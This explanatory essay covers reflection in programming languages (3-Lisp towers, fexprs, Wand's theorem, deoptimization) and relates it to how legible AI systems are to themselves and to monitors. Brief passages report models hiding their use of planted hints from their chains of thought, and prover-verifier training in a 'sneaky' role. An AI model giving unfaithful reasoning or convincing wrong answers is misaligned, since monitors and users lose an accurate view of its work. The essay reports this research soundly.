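# Self-legibility and efficiency in systems that reason about their own code

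## What does it mean for a system to be legible to itself?

In computing, reflection is a running program's ability to inspect and change a representation of itself, with the changes taking effect as it runs. Early machine-code programmers could do this crudely because their machines stored instructions and data in much the same way. In the late 1950s, the programming language Lisp let programs handle their own code as an ordinary data structure, and in the early 1980s computer scientists named the ability and developed a theory of it. Reflection usually makes programs slower, because a language that keeps a program's workings open to inspection cannot simply discard them to gain speed. Language designers therefore have to decide how much speed to give up for reflection.

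Artificial intelligence now involves a similar tradeoff. Nobody writes the inner workings of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and nobody can read most of those workings. Researchers can build systems that are easier to read, but these are often more expensive or less capable. Whether such designs survive competition depends on how large these disadvantages are and who bears them. The history of reflective languages provides an earlier example of the same kind of tradeoff.

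Legibility here means how well a reader can work out what a system is doing, and why, from the system's own structures. Self-legibility means how well the system can do this itself.

### Programs that read their own code

People write programs as source code, which is text with names and comments that a trained reader can follow. A computer's processor executes machine code, which is instructions encoded as numbers. A compiler translates a program from one form into another, typically from source code into a form closer to machine code. An interpreter is a program that executes another program's code step by step. Python compiles source code into bytecode, a compact list of simple instructions, which an interpreter then executes.

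In most languages the interpreter sits out of reach of the program it runs. Brian Cantwell Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, set out to bring it within reach. The system needs an explicit account of itself, in its own language. The running program must be able to inspect and modify that account at any point. And the account must have a causal connection to the computation it describes, in both directions, so that events in the computation show up in the account and edits to the account change what happens next. (Smith also wanted the inspecting code to be open to inspection in its turn, which led to the endless tower of interpreters in 3-Lisp, the thesis's demonstration language.)

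Smith illustrates causal connection with a canoeist who capsizes and works out on reflection that leaning downstream would have helped. The insight is useless if the canoeist then paddles exactly as before, and reflection would be just as useless with no memory of the moments before capsizing. Pattie Maes's 1987 paper *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* uses the example of a program that stores numbers for the position of a robot arm. Moving the arm changes the numbers, and changing the numbers moves the arm. A reflective system has this same two-way connection to itself.

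Here is a small Python program that reads one of its own functions and replaces it:

```python
import inspect

def fee(x):
    return x * 2

text = inspect.getsource(fee)       # read the function's source
exec(text.replace("* 2", "* 3"))    # edit it and install the result
print(fee(10))                      # prints 30
```

This only partly achieves what Smith wanted. The variable `text` holds a copy, and editing the copy does nothing until `exec` compiles it and puts the new function under the old name. If the program then tries to read the source of the new `fee`, Python raises an error because no file contains it, so the edit has made the program a little less legible to itself. The Python documentation's *inspect* page lists a `__code__` attribute on every function, which holds the compiled bytecode. Assigning new bytecode to that attribute is a more direct way to change what the function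 does on its next call, but bytecode is much harder to follow than source.

So each representation is either readable or tightly connected to what runs, but not both. Maes had already identified this problem in languages like 3-Lisp, where one self-representation has to serve both as material for reasoning and as the working implementation, which must be efficient. These requirements often conflict.

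A program's source code describes only what it could do. To find out what it is doing, the program needs its current state as data it can handle. In *Reflection in logic, functional and object-oriented programming*, Demers and Malenfant (1995) use "reification" to mean encoding a running computation's state as such data. Python reifies each active function call as a "frame", an object holding the current line number, the local variables and a link to the caller's frame. Following these links gives a list of the function calls that the program has started but not finished. Demers and Malenfant divide reflection into introspection, in which a program observes its state, and intercession, in which it alters its state or the way its code executes.

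Programming languages can support some forms of self-inspection and self-modification without supporting others. According to the University of Alaska Fairbanks course page *Reflection in Programming* (2026), a running Lua program can list, add and delete an object's members but cannot look inside a function. Standard Forth can print a routine's code but provides no way to transform it.

Smith also argues that self-description requires a theory. In ordinary Lisp, a program cannot access an "environment", the table that pairs variable names with values, because the language has no such object. 3-Lisp programs can, because Smith wrote the language's account of itself in terms of environments. A different theory of Lisp would have let programs inspect different things.

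### Why a language model cannot read its weights like source

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words that the software turns into numbers. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token; the software picks one, appends it and repeats. Most current models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, mixes in information from other tokens, and passes the updated lists to the next layer. These numbers are the activations, and they depend on the input. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer updates the lists. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to billions of weights to improve the outputs, and in ordinary use the weights don't change. Roughly, the weights correspond to a compiled program and the activations to its state while running.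 A chain of thought is text that the model writes for itself while working out an answer.

An AI agent combines a model with a wrapper, a program, often in Python, that feeds text to the model, executes the commands the model writes and returns the results. A model with access to its wrapper's files can read them as text, with names and comments, and edit them as any programmer could. The edits take effect the next time the code runs. If we count the model and wrapper as one system, that system has some real reflection.

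A model's weights are too numerous for it to read all at once. Llama-2-7b, a small model by current standards, has about seven billion weights. At four tokens per number, they would take up some 28 billion tokens, thousands of times more than a model can take in at once. But a model could write a script to go through the file in pieces, so size alone doesn't make the weights illegible.

The deeper problem is that a model's weights have no source code to recover. A compiled Python code object carries the source location along with the bytecode, so debuggers can trace it back to what the programmer wrote (Python documentation, *Code objects*). But nobody wrote the strategies that a model's weights encode. The model learns them from data during training, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes them as "inscrutable to us". A model that opened its own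 weights file would be no better able to understand them than its developers are.

The model also doesn't normally see its weights when it runs, because they act on the input and aren't part of it. If someone asks for the value of a particular weight, the model produces an answer the way it produces any other text, by computing likely next tokens.

Intercession is the easy half for a model. Given the right permissions, it could launch a training script on its own weights, and the change would take effect. But it lacks Smith's first requirement, an account of what the weights do in terms it can reason with.

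A system's fluent self-description can hide a lack of self-legibility. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it learned the phrase in training, not because it inspected its architecture. The paper also notes that models can misdescribe how they calculate. For instance, Claude does mental arithmetic along parallel paths, one approximating the result and another determining the last digits, but when asked how it got the answer, it describes the traditional method.

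### Three readers

A system has at least three possible readers: the system itself, the people who build it, and an outside monitor, which is a person or program that checks the system using whatever access the operator allows. A system that is legible to one of these readers may not be legible to the others.

A program can't always read the code it runs, even when its developers can. For example, many of Python's built-in functions are written in C. The C source is public and Python's developers read it every day, but a Python program that calls `inspect.getsource` on one of these functions gets an error.

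*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports something similar in language models. The experimenters put a "pain" state into a model's activations. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the experimenters could still decode it where the answer forms. Yet across their protocols, including asking while the state was present, the model reported it no more often than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. They could train the model to name the state without error, so the information was available to the model, but it did not report the state without that training.

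Other experiments have been more successful. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered a model's hidden states while keeping the visible text fixed, and found internal components that influence whether the model reports the tampering and which position it names. The study counts a report as introspective only if, among other things, changing the internal state would change the report. This criterion covers Smith's causal connection from event to description, but not the reverse, in which the model revises the description and its workings change as a result.

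A system can also have an advantage over outsiders in predicting its own behaviour. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better, which suggests that it used information that its behaviour alone doesn't reveal. But the survey also covers work by Song and colleagues, who had models judge, for example, whether sentences were grammatical. They found that a model's stated judgments matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The survey calls the overall evidence mixed, which seems right, since any privileged access models have to their own workings is patchy.

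The monitor's position has its own weakness. In another experiment that *Agentic Large Language Models* covers, researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints and admitted it in only a minority of their chains of thought. The researchers knew about the hints because they had put them there. A monitor with nothing but the written reasoning would usually have read a plausible derivation and missed the real cause. (Researchers call a monitor's ability to predict a model's behaviour from what it can see monitorability, and they can measure it.)

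### The legibility tax

The phrase "legibility tax" entered the language-model literature through a slightly narrower idea of legibility, which concerns whether a checker can verify that a solution is correct, regardless of how the model arrived at it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied this with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They found that a model trained only for correct answers was highly accurate, but people under time pressure struggled to evaluate its solutions. They then trained the model against a small "verifier" model. The larger model earned reward for correct and convincing solutions in a helpful role, and for wrong and convincing ones in a sneaky role, while the verifier learned to tell the two apart. The helpful solutions became easier for people to check, but only about 60% were correct, compared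 with 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

One measure of the legibility tax is the opaque design's performance minus the legible design's when both have the same budget. Another is the ratio of the resources they need to reach the same performance. If the legible design needs L(q) to reach performance q and the opaque design needs O(q), the tax is L(q)/O(q). A ratio of 1 means legibility requires no extra resources, and a ratio of 2 means it doubles them.

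*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay on the costs of making AI systems behave as intended, converts a performance gap into a ratio by measuring how much extra computing the worse-performing model needs, when in use, to catch up. If the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%, or a ratio of 2. If it must produce four answers on a tenth of tasks, the essay puts the tax at 40%. (Counting only the three extra answers, as the first example does, gives 30%.) The conversion can fail. If no amount of extra computing raises the legible model from 60% to 80%, the ratio at 80% has no finite value, even though the gap is still 20 points.

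A legibility tax can also move from one form to the other, and a study that reports only one form will miss the shift. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, repeated a version of the OpenAI experiment with smaller models. Training for correctness alone reached 57.0% accuracy, while training for correctness and checkability together reached 22.3%. They then used one model to solve the problem without having to make its solution checkable, and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solution in checkable form without changing the answer. Accuracy was 56.9%, nearly the same as with training for correctness alone.

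Two models now have to run instead of one, each writing up to 2,048 tokens, and the accuracy figures don't account for the added computation. Kim and Lee also ran no tests with human readers, and they suggest that part of the original gap may have come from giving the combined model no room to reason before writing its proof. The translator's text can also fall short of legibility in the fuller sense. Because the translator only has to match the solver's answer, it can write a sound argument for that answer without recording how the solver found it.

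It also matters whether the extra computation happens during training or every time the system is used. The extra rounds against a verifier happen once per model, so a developer can spread that computation over every later use, while the translator has to run again for each query.

Human effort is the easiest resource to overlook because benchmarks rarely measure it. Smith got 3-Lisp working within a few weeks of deciding to build it, then needed the rest of the year to explain its design in plain English. He estimated that the formulation took about ten times as much work as the implementation. He thought this was one reason fully reflective systems are hard to build, because someone has to write down a complete theory of the system before the system can use it.

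## Why does full self-inspection slow a program down?

Smith had to work out the theory behind 3-Lisp only once, but a fully reflective language also takes extra time whenever a program runs. 3-Lisp shows where that extra time goes, because Smith gave programs as much access to the interpreter as his theory of Lisp allowed.

### The reflective tower

An interpreter running a Lisp program keeps track of the expression it is working on, the environment (the table of variable names and values) and the continuation (the work that remains once the current expression has a value). Lisp puts the operator first, so `(+ 2 (* 3 x))` means 2 + 3x. When the interpreter reaches `(* 3 x)`, the environment holds the value of `x`, and the continuation amounts to "add 2 to the result, then carry on with the rest of the program".

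In an ordinary Lisp, the environment and the continuation sit inside the interpreter, where the program can't access them. One way to expose them is to write the interpreter in Lisp, so that both become ordinary Lisp data. Programmers had already written such interpreters, which they call meta-circular. But Smith (1984) points out in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* that a meta-circular interpreter has no causal connection to the system it models, so a program that reads one can learn how Lisp works in general but nothing about its own current state.

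In 3-Lisp, the user's program runs at level 0 on an interpreter at level 1, which is also written in 3-Lisp. That interpreter runs on another copy of itself at level 2, and so on without end, forming a reflective tower. The program can define reflective procedures, whose code runs one level above the code that calls them, as if it were part of the interpreter. The tower has no top because a reflective procedure is itself 3-Lisp code and may call other reflective procedures, which need a level above to run in.

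Suppose the program contains the call `(foo a b)`, and `foo` is a reflective procedure:

1. The level-1 interpreter looks up `foo` and finds that it is reflective.
2. For an ordinary procedure, the interpreter would now work out the values of `a` and `b`. For a reflective one it skips this step.
3. It runs the body of `foo` directly, at level 1, and passes it three things: the unevaluated expressions `a` and `b`, the current environment and the current continuation.
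4. The body usually finishes by giving a result to the continuation, and the program at level 0 resumes with that result as the value of `(foo a b)`.

Only one line of Smith's 34-line interpreter makes the direct call in step 3, and he describes that line as the essence of 3-Lisp. His simplest example is a procedure that always produces 3:

```lisp
(define THREE
  (lambda reflect [[] env cont]
    (cont '3)))
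```

Evaluating `(+ 11 (three))` gives 14. The body ignores the environment and hands the numeral 3 to the continuation, which adds 11 to it.

A reflective procedure can also return without calling the continuation. Des Rivières and Smith (1984), in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, demonstrate this with a procedure called `QUIT`:

```lisp
(define QUIT
  (lambda reflect [args env cont]
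    'DONE))
```

In their sample session, the number in the prompt shows which level's interpreter is reading the input. The user types `(quit)` at the prompt `1>`, and the answer `'DONE` comes back labelled `2=`. The body of `QUIT` ran as part of the level-1 interpreter, so when it returned, that interpreter had finished, and level 2 printed its final result. The user then types `(+ 2 (quit))` at level 2, and level 3 replies `'DONE`. The addition never happens, because it existed only as pending work in the continuation that `QUIT` threw away. (The user can get a level back by calling the interpreter's main loop by name.)

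With this machinery, users can write many features that other languages build in. Smith gives short definitions of `IF`, `QUOTE`, an escape operator that abandons a computation partway through, and a small debugger that pauses the program and shows its environment and continuation.

Even so, the tower doesn't expose everything. Des Rivières and Smith wrote the interpreter to account for variables and control flow. A program can't use it to find out how the machine stores data structures, handles errors or performs input and output.

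### Running an infinite tower on a finite machine

If every interpreter needed another one to run it, no program could ever start. Even a short stack of interpreters would be very slow. Suppose an interpreter takes k steps to carry out one step of the program it runs. If a second interpreter runs the first, each of those k steps takes k steps, for a total of k². With n interpreters, the slowdown is kⁿ. If k is 10 and n is 3, for example, the program runs 1,000 times slower, and a one-second job takes nearly 17 minutes. A k of 10 is reasonable, since des Rivières and Smith remark that people typically measure interpretive overhead in orders of magnitude.

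Their solution relies on the fact that almost every level of the tower does the same thing. When an ordinary program runs at level 0, level 1 processes the user's code, but level 2 and every level above it process only the interpreter's standard code. Des Rivières and Smith call such levels "boring" and define a program's degree of introspection as the smallest number m such that every level above m is boring. An ordinary program has degree 1. A program with reflective procedures runs user code at level 1, so level 2 is not boring and the program has degree 2. If those procedures call reflective procedures of their own, the degree is 3.

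A conventional implementation of Lisp can run any program of degree 1 without a tower. For higher degrees, des Rivières and Smith first describe a crude method. The conventional implementation runs the program until it reaches a reflective call, then restarts the whole computation with one real copy of the 3-Lisp interpreter between itself and the program. It adds another copy each time it reaches a reflective call it can't run. This method works for any program of finite degree, but it repeats work, and the program runs through the extra interpreters until it finishes.

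The better method creates a level partway through the computation. Each level implements the one below, so the implementation can use its own internal state to construct the environment and continuation that a level-1 interpreter would have if it had been running from the start. It passes these to the reflective procedure and continues one level up. When the work at that level becomes routine again, the implementation absorbs the level's state and returns to running the user's program directly.

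Shifting back down matters as much as shifting up. Suppose that 1% of a program's steps need one extra level, which makes each of them take k = 10 times as long, and that shifting takes no time. The program then takes 0.99 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09 times as long as it would with no reflection. If the implementation shifted up at the start and never came down, the program would take 10 times as long.

Moving back down a level is also harder than moving up, because a reflective procedure may have planted what des Rivières and Smith call a time bomb, a change at a higher level that takes effect only later. The implementation can stop running that level, but it has to keep enough of the level's state to bring it back. *3-lisp*, a programmer's notes on porting Smith's code to a modern Lisp system, mentions that a reflective procedure may also start a modified copy of the interpreter's main loop and never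 return.

None of this requires infinite memory. Smith made the interpreter tail-recursive, meaning that it doesn't build up records of its own state as it runs, so a copy that is only running another copy has nothing new to store. He and des Rivières wrote a program that simulates the whole tower in about 50 lines of 2-Lisp, the non-reflective language underneath 3-Lisp. Smith described his original implementation as extremely inefficient, but the programmer who ported it found it "remarkably fast", though he or she gave no timings.

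Level-shifting removes most of the overhead of unused levels, but any call might be reflective, so the implementation must always be able to produce the environment and continuation. Des Rivières and Smith say this is why reflective languages are harder to implement than others. In an appendix, des Rivières adds that one can't simply translate the 3-Lisp interpreter into C or microcode, because it isn't a closed program. At any reflective call, control may pass from the interpreter to user-written code.

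### Decisions that have to stay open

Compilers speed up programs largely by making decisions before the program runs, such as which piece of code a name refers to, where in memory a variable is stored, and whether a calculation is needed at all. This is called early binding, and the compiler does the work only once. With late binding, these decisions are left until the program is running, and the machine may have to repeat the work every time it reaches that point in the program, perhaps millions of times. Reflection pushes a language towards late binding because a program that can inspect and change its own workings can inspect or reverse any of these decisions at any moment.

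An optimizing compiler replaces the expression `(* 2 3)` with `6`, a step known as constant folding, so the running program never multiplies. This is safe if `*` still means multiplication when the program reaches that point, and if nothing can read the original expression. A reflective program can break both conditions. It might give `*` a new meaning, or it might pass the expression to a procedure that counts its parts. That procedure would find three parts in the original expression but only a single number after folding.

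One response is to keep the original as well as the optimized version. Python's standard implementation does something like this when it folds `2 * 3` into 6 in the bytecode, since `inspect.getsource` still returns the text `2 * 3` from the source file. But that text is only a copy, and an ordinary Python function receives the value of its argument, never the expression. The problem is harder in a language where a procedure can receive the expression itself while the program is running.

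Early Lisps had a feature that did this, the fexpr. If `f` is an ordinary function, then `(f (* 2 3))` passes it the number 6. If `f` is a macro, it receives the expression `(* 2 3)` during compilation, so the compiler can optimize the code the macro produces. If `f` is a fexpr, it receives the expression `(* 2 3)` at run time. A fexpr is thus a partial version of a 3-Lisp reflective procedure. *Behavioral Reflection*, a programmer's introduction to the subject, describes fexprs as exposing one part of the interpreter's state, the expression under evaluation, and Scheme's `call/cc` as exposing another, the continuation.

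Fexprs are awkward for a compiler even in programs that never use them. Consider this function:

```lisp
(define (try f)
  (f (* 2 3)))
```

Some other part of the program decides what `f` is, possibly after compilation. Folding `(* 2 3)` is harmless if every caller passes an ordinary function, but the compiler has to leave the expression as it stands unless it can rule out a caller passing a fexpr. The Racket-hosted documentation for Fexpress, an experimental fexpr system, gives the need to keep some expressions intact until run time as the general reason that fexprs interfere with compilation.

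Letting programs inspect their environments can also slow them down. In *R6 counterproposal*, a message to a mailing list about the Scheme standard, Costanza responded to a suggestion that the language should turn environments into data only where a program requests them. He replied that any call might invoke a fexpr, and any fexpr might request the environment. Analysing the fexprs in advance can't always rule this out, because they can contain arbitrary programs and no analysis can predict what every program will do. In general, then, the implementation has to keep every environment available. A compiler that could otherwise discard variable names and hold the values in processor registers must instead keep a table that the program may never read.

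### Wand's theorem

Mitchell Wand's 1998 paper *The Theory of Fexprs is Trivial* proves that adding fexprs to a language can leave almost no expression equal to any other. Mathematicians call such a theory "trivial".

Wand worked with the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that contains only variables, functions and function calls. The function that takes x and returns T is written λx.T. He added two operations, `fexpr` and `eval`. If ⌜T⌝ stands for the expression T encoded as data that a program can take apart, the rules are roughly these:

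```
(λx.T) V       →   T, with V in place of x
(fexpr V) T    →   V ⌜T⌝
eval ⌜T⌝       →   T
```

The top line is an ordinary function call. In the middle line, V receives the text of T unevaluated. The bottom line turns data back into running code.

The theorem concerns contextual equivalence, the idea that two pieces of code are interchangeable. A context, written C[ ], is a program with a hole in it. M and N are contextually equivalent if, for every possible context, C[M] and C[N] have the same observable outcome. The only outcome Wand observes is whether the program halts, but a context can usually convert other differences into this one, for example by halting if the result is 6 and looping forever if it is not. Meyer (2005), in *Scheme Equations*, an MIT course handout, uses the relation to explain why replacing `(+ 1 2)` with `3` is always acceptable in the Scheme expressions he considers,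 since the replacement doesn't change the observable outcome in any context.

Wand proved that once the language has fexprs, two expressions are contextually equivalent if and only if they are the same apart from the names of their bound variables, as λx.x and λy.y are.

One direction of the proof is easy, since consistently renaming a function's parameter doesn't change what the function does. For the other direction, suppose that M and N differ by more than renaming. Then their encodings ⌜M⌝ and ⌜N⌝ differ too, and there is some position where the difference first appears. Write an ordinary function P that walks through an encoding to that position, halts if it finds what M has there, and loops forever otherwise. Now use this context:

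```
(fexpr P) [ ]
```

With M in the hole, P receives ⌜M⌝ and the program halts, but with N, P receives ⌜N⌝ and the program runs forever. The context distinguishes M from N, so they aren't equivalent. This holds even if M and N would always produce the same value, because the program never evaluates them.

The plain lambda calculus escapes this because it has no way to turn an expression into its own text. Kavvos (2017), in *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion*, gives a short argument for this, due to Henk Barendregt. Let I be the function λx.x, which returns whatever it receives. Applying I to itself gives I, so "I I" and "I" are equal. Suppose there were a term Q that turned any expression into its encoding. Equal inputs must give equal outputs, so Q (I I) would have to equal Q I. But the encodings of "I I" and "I" are different pieces of data, and the calculus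 never equates two such pieces of data. Therefore Q can't exist. Adding `fexpr` to the language makes Q easy to define, as `fexpr (λx.x)`, and then it is the equations that have to go. (The opposite operation, which takes an encoding and runs it, causes no such trouble. Stephen Kleene showed in 1936 that the plain calculus can already do it.)

An optimizer that rewrites source code relies on its replacements being safe wherever they occur. It folds constants, deletes code whose result is never used, and replaces a call to a small function with the function's body. Wand's theorem implies that none of these replacements is safe in every context. The only replacement that is always safe is renaming variables, which doesn't make the program faster.

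The theorem still leaves room for optimization. It contains no slowdown factor, and it covers all contexts, including ones that no real program contains. If a compiler can see a whole program and establish that no fexpr will ever receive a particular `(* 2 3)`, it can replace that expression with `6`. But it has to analyse the surrounding program to justify each optimization, whereas a compiler for an ordinary language could apply a general rule. Costanza's argument shows that this analysis sometimes has no answer.

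### Shutt's reply

Some ways of treating code as data avoid this effect. Lisp's `quote` marks an expression as data, so `(quote (* 2 3))` yields a list of three items. Wand credited Albert Meyer with an early version of his result, but Meyer thought that `quote` was probably harmless. In a 1984 remark reproduced in *Is contextual equivalence of a language with quote and eval, like Scheme* (DAY, 2012), Meyer observed that `quote` acts only when the system parses the program, and that a program cannot pass it to a procedure as an argument. The compiler can therefore find every quoted expression in the source, leave it alone, and fold the rest. With fexprs, the compiler cannot tell in advance which expressions the program will treat as data.

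In *Fexprs as the basis of Lisp function application*, his doctoral dissertation at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, John Shutt (2010) defended fexprs, which Lisp designers had avoided for decades. He designed a language, Kernel, in which every ordinary function is a fexpr inside a wrapper that evaluates the arguments first. He also developed a family of formal systems for it, the vau calculi, and showed that they have many useful equations.

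Both results are correct, and Shutt explained how in a 2013 blog post, *Explicit evaluation*. A formal system for a language like this needs a way to distinguish an expression waiting to run from one that is merely data. Wand's system treats every expression as code to run unless something around it, such as a fexpr call, makes it data. Shutt calls this implicit evaluation. Under it, any expression can be turned into data by placing it in a suitable context, and this makes the theory trivial. The vau calculus has explicit evaluation, in which every expression is data unless a marker immediately around it schedules it to run.

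In the vau calculus, then, `(* 2 3)` on its own is a list of three items. The request to evaluate it in an environment e is a different term, `[eval (* 2 3) e]`. If `*` has its usual meaning in e, the calculation goes like this, with `mul` standing for the built-in multiplication:

```
[eval (* 2 3) e]
→  [combine [eval * e] (2 3) e]
→  [combine [wrap mul] (2 3) e]
→  [combine mul ([eval 2 e] [eval 3 e]) e]
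→  [combine mul (2 3) e]
→  6
```

Here `combine` means "call this procedure with these operands", and `wrap` is the wrapper that causes the operands to be evaluated. Once the `eval` marker is in place, no surrounding context can block these steps or access the text `(* 2 3)`. A compiler may therefore replace `[eval (* 2 3) e]` with `6` anywhere, which restores constant folding for expressions marked with `eval`. The calculus also keeps the ordinary equations of functional programming. Shutt points out that removing the symbols, lists and environments leaves the standard lambda calculus in which functions evaluate their arguments before using them.

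Shutt concedes, however, that Wand's answer to his own question still holds. He defines Wand's relation inside the vau calculus, counting two source expressions as equivalent if they are interchangeable wherever a programmer might write them, and finds that only identical expressions are equivalent. The useful equations all involve terms like `[eval (* 2 3) e]`, which describe a stage in the computation and can't appear in a source file. Shutt thinks Wand was really studying computational reflection in general and that the title about fexprs is misleading. Kavvos reads the theorem much more broadly, as the end of the long attempt to give Smith's towers a useful mathematical semantics, but he shows in his own thesis that a good deal of reflection is still possible. He gives code and values separate types, so a program can run code and combine pieces of it but can't turn an arbitrary value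 back into the code behind it. He proves that the resulting language is consistent.

Shutt's reply means that a compiler can optimize `(* 2 3)` only after establishing that the program will evaluate the expression and that `*` will have its usual meaning when it does. Where it can establish both, the slowdown from fexprs may largely disappear. *Practical compilation of fexprs using partial evaluation* (Braswell, 2023) describes a compiler that runs the predictable parts of a program in advance. On one benchmark, it handled fexprs 233 times faster than NewLisp, an interpreted language that supports them.

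## How did language implementers reduce the cost?

Reflective programs can change their own workings at any moment, but most of them rarely do. Some language implementers therefore built systems that run fast while nothing has changed and fall back on a slower method when something has. Others used translation to remove the extra interpreters, or allowed reflection only during compilation.

### Caching reflective calls

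In languages like Java and Smalltalk, every object belongs to a class, and the class supplies the object's methods, which are the functions a program can call on it. To run `obj.foo()`, the system finds the class of `obj` and searches it, and then its parent classes, for a method called `foo`. An inline cache avoids repeating the search by storing the last object's class and the method the search found, at the place in the code where the call occurs. If the next object has the same class, the system needs only one comparison before it runs the method. In 1991, the implementers of Self, a research language related to Smalltalk, extended the cache to hold several classes.

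A reflective call such as `obj.invoke(name)` is harder to cache because the method's name is a value that the program works out as it runs. Two calls on objects of the same class may need different methods. Marr, Seaton and Ducasse (2015), in *Zero-Overhead Metaprogramming*, handled this with a dispatch chain, which checks the name first and the class second:

```
obj.invoke(name):

name is "foo"?
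    class is Account?  →  run Account's foo
    class is Invoice?  →  run Invoice's foo
    otherwise          →  search for foo and add an entry
otherwise              →  add an entry for the new name
```

On the first call of `obj.invoke("foo")`, the chain is empty, so the system does the full search and stores the result. On the next call with the same name and class, the system finds the method with two comparisons. If the chain reaches a set length, the system stops adding entries and uses a general search that works for any name.

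The larger gain comes from the just-in-time compiler, which translates heavily used code into machine code while the program runs. The chain gives this compiler a specific method, so it can replace the call with the method's body and optimize the result. The optimized code still needs a guard, a quick check that the assumption behind it holds. An ordinary call also needs a guard for the class. The compiler can drop the check on the name if it can establish that the name never varies at that point.

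Marr and colleagues first measured existing systems. On HotSpot, the standard virtual machine for Java 8, a call through Java's usual reflection interface took about 6 times as long as a direct call. Dynamic proxies, objects that intercept calls and pass them on, took 6.5 times as long. Method handles, a newer interface, took up to 7 times as long, but had no overhead if the program stored the handle in a constant field. PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, had no overhead for reflective calls or proxies.

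These multiples come from methods that do little more than read a field and add a number. If the extra time per call is fixed, a type of call that makes these methods take six times as long would add only about 5% to the running time of a method that does 100 times as much work.

They then added dispatch chains to two implementations of SOM, a small Smalltalk for teaching and research. The two used different kinds of just-in-time compiler, but each compiler produced the same machine code for reflective calls as for direct ones, apart from memory offsets.

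They also tested a Ruby implementation on psd.rb, a library for processing Photoshop images. Its routines for combining image layers could perform 19 reflective operations for a single pixel. Because reflection was slow, developers had already rewritten the critical parts in C, which made the library harder to maintain and contribute to. Dispatch chains made 18 of the layer-combining routines 10 to 20 times faster, with no changes to the library.

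A metaobject protocol goes further than reflective calls by letting a program change how its objects behave. The rules for operations such as reading an object's field or calling its methods are stored in another object, the metaobject, which the program can replace. In one of Marr and colleagues' examples, a metaobject intercepts every attempt to write to an object's field and raises an error if the object belongs to a different part of the program. A simple protocol of this kind added 49% to running time in PyPy. SOM cached metaobjects in the same way as method names. Moving an operation into a metaobject then added no measurable time, except in one test where the compiler used a different machine instruction for addition.

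A smaller overhead remained for programs that never used the protocol, because any object might get a new metaobject and so some guards had to stay. Across 22 benchmarks, this overhead averaged 3.6% in one version of SOM and 8.6% in the other, for legibility taxes of 1.036 and 1.086. The worst case was 38.2%.

Since those tests, Java 18 has rebuilt Java's own reflection on top of method handles (OpenJDK's *JEP 416*, 2021). In OpenJDK's benchmarks, a reflective call to an object's method fell from 78 to 33 nanoseconds when the program kept the reflective `Method` object in a constant field, but rose from 80 to 90 nanoseconds when the program kept it in an ordinary variable. Reading fields reflectively became 51–77% slower in such cases, although tests with three real libraries that convert objects to and from stored data showed no slowdown. OpenJDK did not time a direct call alongside these,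 so we can't use its figures to update the sixfold overhead from 2015. They do show that programs gain most when they settle in advance which method they will call.

### Rebuilding the source-level view on demand

Optimized machine code is hard to inspect because the compiler has removed variables, merged functions and reordered steps. Yee explains in a survey that programs written in Self were too slow to be practical without heavy optimization, but heavy optimization made them difficult to debug.

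*Debugging Optimized Code with Dynamic Deoptimization* (Hölzle, Chambers and Ungar, 1992) described a way to keep a program both fast and inspectable. The program normally runs as optimized code. When someone asks to see its state, the system rebuilds the state that unoptimized code would have had at that moment. Only the function calls under inspection lose their optimizations, and everything else continues at full speed.

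The method depends on records that the compiler writes as it optimizes. Consider two functions, written here in Python:

```python
def fee(x):
    rate = 2
    log(x)
    return x * rate

def bill(p):
    return fee(p) + 1
```

An optimizing compiler might merge `fee` into `bill`, leaving machine code that calls `log(p)` and then computes `p * 2 + 1`. The function `fee` no longer has a frame of its own, and the variables `x` and `rate` have disappeared. But the compiler keeps a record for the point where the code calls `log`:

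```
in fee, line 3:       x is in stack slot 1; rate is the constant 2
  called by bill, line 7:    p is in stack slot 1
```

Suppose the program calls `bill(10)` and a programmer stops it inside `log`. The system then works as follows:

1. It finds the position in the machine code and looks up the matching record.
2. It reads 10 from stack slot 1, which gives `p` and `x`, and takes the value of `rate` from the record.
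3. It creates separate frames for `bill` and `fee` and fills in these values.
4. It compiles unoptimized versions of both functions. When `log` returns, the program continues in the unoptimized `fee`.

The rebuilt view is exact because the compiler recorded how to recover the value of every variable it moved or removed. Nobody has such a record for the activations of a neural network. Des Rivières and Smith's implementation of 3-Lisp similarly constructed the environment and continuation that a higher-level interpreter would have had.

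The compiler writes these records only for interrupt points, such as function calls and the ends of loops. Between these points it can reorder the work freely, and the state of the machine may not correspond to any line of the source. If a programmer asks to stop between two interrupt points, the program runs on to the next one, and Hölzle and colleagues note that the programmer doesn't see the difference.

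Self also let programmers edit a function while the program was running. The system discarded any optimized code that depended on the old version and rebuilt the affected frames. Programmers could therefore both inspect and modify a program that normally ran as optimized code.

Yee describes how implementers later used deoptimization mainly for speed. A compiler can assume that `*` keeps its usual meaning, replace `(* 2 3)` with `6`, and record that the machine code depends on that assumption. If the program redefines `*`, the system discards that code and deoptimizes any call still using it. Because the system can undo the replacement later, the replacement only has to be safe now, not in every context as in Wand's theorem.

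Deoptimization still limits the compiler, which can't discard a value that the source-level view may need at the next interrupt point unless the system can recompute it. Some optimizations also destroy information that no record can restore. For example, many Lisp compilers reuse a function's frame when its last step is to call another function. This saves memory, but the debugger can no longer show the overwritten frame.

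### Compiling the tower away

A 3-Lisp implementation avoids running the levels of its tower of interpreters that do only routine work. Another approach is to run all the interpreters during compilation, so that the finished program does none of their work.

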